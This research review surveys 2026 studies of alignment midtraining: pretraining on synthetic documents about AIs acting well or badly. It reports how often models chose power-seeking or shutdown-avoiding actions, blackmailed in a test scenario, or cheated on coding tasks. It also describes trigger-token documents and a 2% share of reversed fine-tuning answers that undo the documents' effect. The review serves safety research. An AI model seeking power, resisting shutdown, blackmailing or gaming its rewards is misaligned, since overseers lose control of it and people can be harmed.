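Ordinary pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems, in sources such as science fiction and safety research. If most of them describe AIs that deceive or seize power, a model might learn to predict such behaviour from an AI assistant and then produce it when acting as one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One received ordinary web text, and another received text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose good actions in one model's documents and bad actions in the other's.

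The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good action and a harmful one that would help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown. The researchers had written the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these questions, which came from articles and podcasts. They set aside the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
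|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The filtered model had probably read little about how an AI should act in such situations, while many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful option and rejects it.

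Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then trained them on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Both sets included safety examples. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. The gap had narrowed from 36 points to 25. Most of the benefit remained when those documents were added only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After fine-tuning, and without the assistant prompt, that model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout.

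The effect is large, and the fine-tuning was the same for every model. But each question from the articles had more than 2,800 good documents on average, so the first column partly measures whether a model learned the answers. The textbook questions reduce this worry but don't remove it, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format. Tice and colleagues pretrained each model only once.

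After fine-tuning, the model given extra documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one given ordinary text, which doesn't fit the simple idea that models imitate the AIs they read about. Perhaps bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested documents from the same collection on a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about AIs that chose good actions, another trained on the same amount about AIs that chose bad ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and factual questions.

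On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study and tended to fade with reasoning training. OpenAI then ran tests that were less similar to the training documents, including chat tests that covered deception in real ChatGPT conversations and a blackmail scenario. In most of these tests, the model trained on documents about good AIs behaved similarly to the one trained on documents about bad AIs. The good-AI model did better on blackmail, but the bad-AI model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

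Both models trained on extra documents did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained without them. This resembles the odd result from Tice and colleagues. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make AI misbehaviour a more prominent subject for the model. In the agentic tests, which included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

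### Which difference explains the disagreement

The main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Documents | Later training | Tests | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Invented AIs choosing good or bad actions | Conversations and answer pairs, some about safety | Two-option questions | Large |
| OpenAI | Part of the same collection | Reasoning, with no safety examples | The same questions, chat and agentic tasks | Small, then inconsistent |
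| Li and colleagues | The model's principles and the reasons for them | Conversations that follow those principles | Agentic tasks | Large in one model |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | Chat, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Blackmail and similar temptations | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% before reinforcement learning |

Differences between the tests explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI found the expected order on one test but no consistent order on others. It used the same models throughout, so neither the documents nor the later training can explain that contrast. Tice and colleagues might have found the same contrast, but their models were too weak for agentic tasks.

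Distance from the documents can't be the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues both found improvements in agentic tests that their documents did not describe. The lack of safety examples, which OpenAI left out to isolate the effect of the documents, probably matters more. If midtraining works mainly by influencing which of the rules that fit the safety examples a model learns, it should have little effect without those examples. Li and colleagues likewise found that documents without the matching fine-tuning had much less effect than the two together.

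Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. Training on their documents helped even when only generic chat data followed, and the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. But their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers, so the two results on persistence don't contradict each other.

The kind of document may also matter. Documents about invented AIs may not teach a model how it should act itself, and models may generalize better from reasons than from actions. Yet 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in one of Anthropic's experiments, so documents can work even when they are fictional. The amount of text is a weaker explanation, because Tice and colleagues needed only 500 million synthetic tokens near the end of training, not many more than OpenAI's 340 million.

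In one experiment, Baines and colleagues varied only the training that came after midtraining. They midtrained a Gemma model on documents favouring one of two ways to do a task, then trained it on cases where both ways gave the same answer. The documents made the model choose the favoured way 34 percentage points more often when the later training was supervised fine-tuning, but only 8 points more often when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted phrases from the documents and then chose the other way.

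### A few examples that disagree

That task came from an invented world in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can choose the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter, which has rules about qualifications and fair turns but never mentions price. Baines and colleagues midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who either followed the charter or chose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches would lead to the same crew.

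In new cases where the rules disagreed, the model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The first model's rate fell to 13%, and the second's fell to 46%. When asked about the charter in conversation, the first model still described and endorsed it about as much as before.

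The small percentage makes midtraining look weaker than it is. The other 98% of the examples fit both rules, so every example that distinguished the rules favoured the new one. If the charter rule gave each of these 164 choices a probability of 1%, together they would reduce its odds by a factor of 10³²⁸ relative to a rule that predicted them all with certainty. No realistic preference from midtraining would outweigh that evidence. The uneven falls also suggest that price is the easier rule to learn, which is plausible because the charter involves several conditions and tie-breaks.

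In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues repeated the email-agent study on Qwen2.5 and reversed some of the fine-tuning answers to oppose the Model Spec. This experiment is more worrying for developers because most of its examples supported the intended rule.

| Reversed answers | Harmful actions with midtraining | Harmful actions without midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |
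| 20% | 67% | not given here |

When 2% of the answers opposed the Model Spec, midtraining still halved the rate of harmful actions, but the other 98%, which were good, could not keep it low. At 20%, the model took harmful actions as often as it had before any of this training. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its starting rate only at 80%.

### Principles without demonstrations

Midtraining would be most useful for behaviour that developers can't demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that clearly followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. The midtraining documents covered the other two. With these documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses in 53% of cases, up from 19% without them, and a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters did so in 37%, up from 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents'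 worked examples of these clauses with general descriptions, so part of what looked like generalization from principles depended on those examples.

In a second setting, the models were trained first on text about "Python 4", an invented programming language, and then on programs that used four of its unusual rules. The largest model had applied four other rules in about 75% of the relevant test problems before this fine-tuning, and in only 50% afterwards. Examples that never use a rule may teach a model to leave it out. Safety data could do the same to principles that its examples never use, though an invented programming language is a distant analogy for ethical behaviour.

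Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that the advantage of value documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Google DeepMind's team found that midtraining helped Gemini 3 Flash on most but not all of their safety tests. They spent many weeks getting midtraining to work at all, and it often damaged the model's other abilities.

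Several groups have tried to use training documents to stop bad behavior learned in narrow fine-tuning from spreading to other situations. Tice and colleagues found no protection against emergent misalignment, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure for models that learn to exploit flaws in their rewards. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific method in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a token and midtrained a model on documents in which AIs behave unsafely only when that token is present. They then fine-tuned the model on reckless advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

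In a model with 120 billion parameters, midtraining reduced bad advice from 49% to 21% of answers and broader misbehaviour from 41% to 17%, with the same prompts used in both cases. The midtrained model still picked up harmless features of the training data, such as answering in German. But the results did not replicate reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting reduced bad advice further and needed no special documents.

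### Whether the documents make a value easier to extract

None of these experiments measured extractability in bits before and after midtraining. Joshi and colleagues came closest. They trained a linear probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a question would be true, using the model's activations while it read the question. The probe reached an F-score of about 0.65, which was better than chance. They didn't compare models in which truthfulness was easier or harder to extract, so the probe's results don't show whether ease of extraction affects how far truthfulness spreads.

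Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* makes a conjecture similar to the extractability account. Values common in pretraining text may be easier to teach because the model only has to learn a pointer to something it already represents in detail. Midtraining could help by making the representation clearer or by supplying the pointer.

Testing what a model can say about its values isn't enough to tell whether it will act on them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled Anthropic's constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But midtrained models at Google DeepMind could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them, and Baines and colleagues' charter models kept their knowledge while their choices reversed. Mehri and Schütze also found that stated knowledge was the weaker predictor.

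The cheese experiment would be a good way to test whether midtraining works through extractability. Before fine-tuning the two Llama models, a researcher could measure how many bits a probe needs to identify affordable items and how many it needs to identify American ones. If it does, the probe should need fewer bits for the value in each model's own documents. However, an 8-billion-parameter model can probably already recognise affordable and American things easily. In that case the number of bits would hardly change, and the documents must have taught the model something else, such as which of the two properties explains what the assistant likes.
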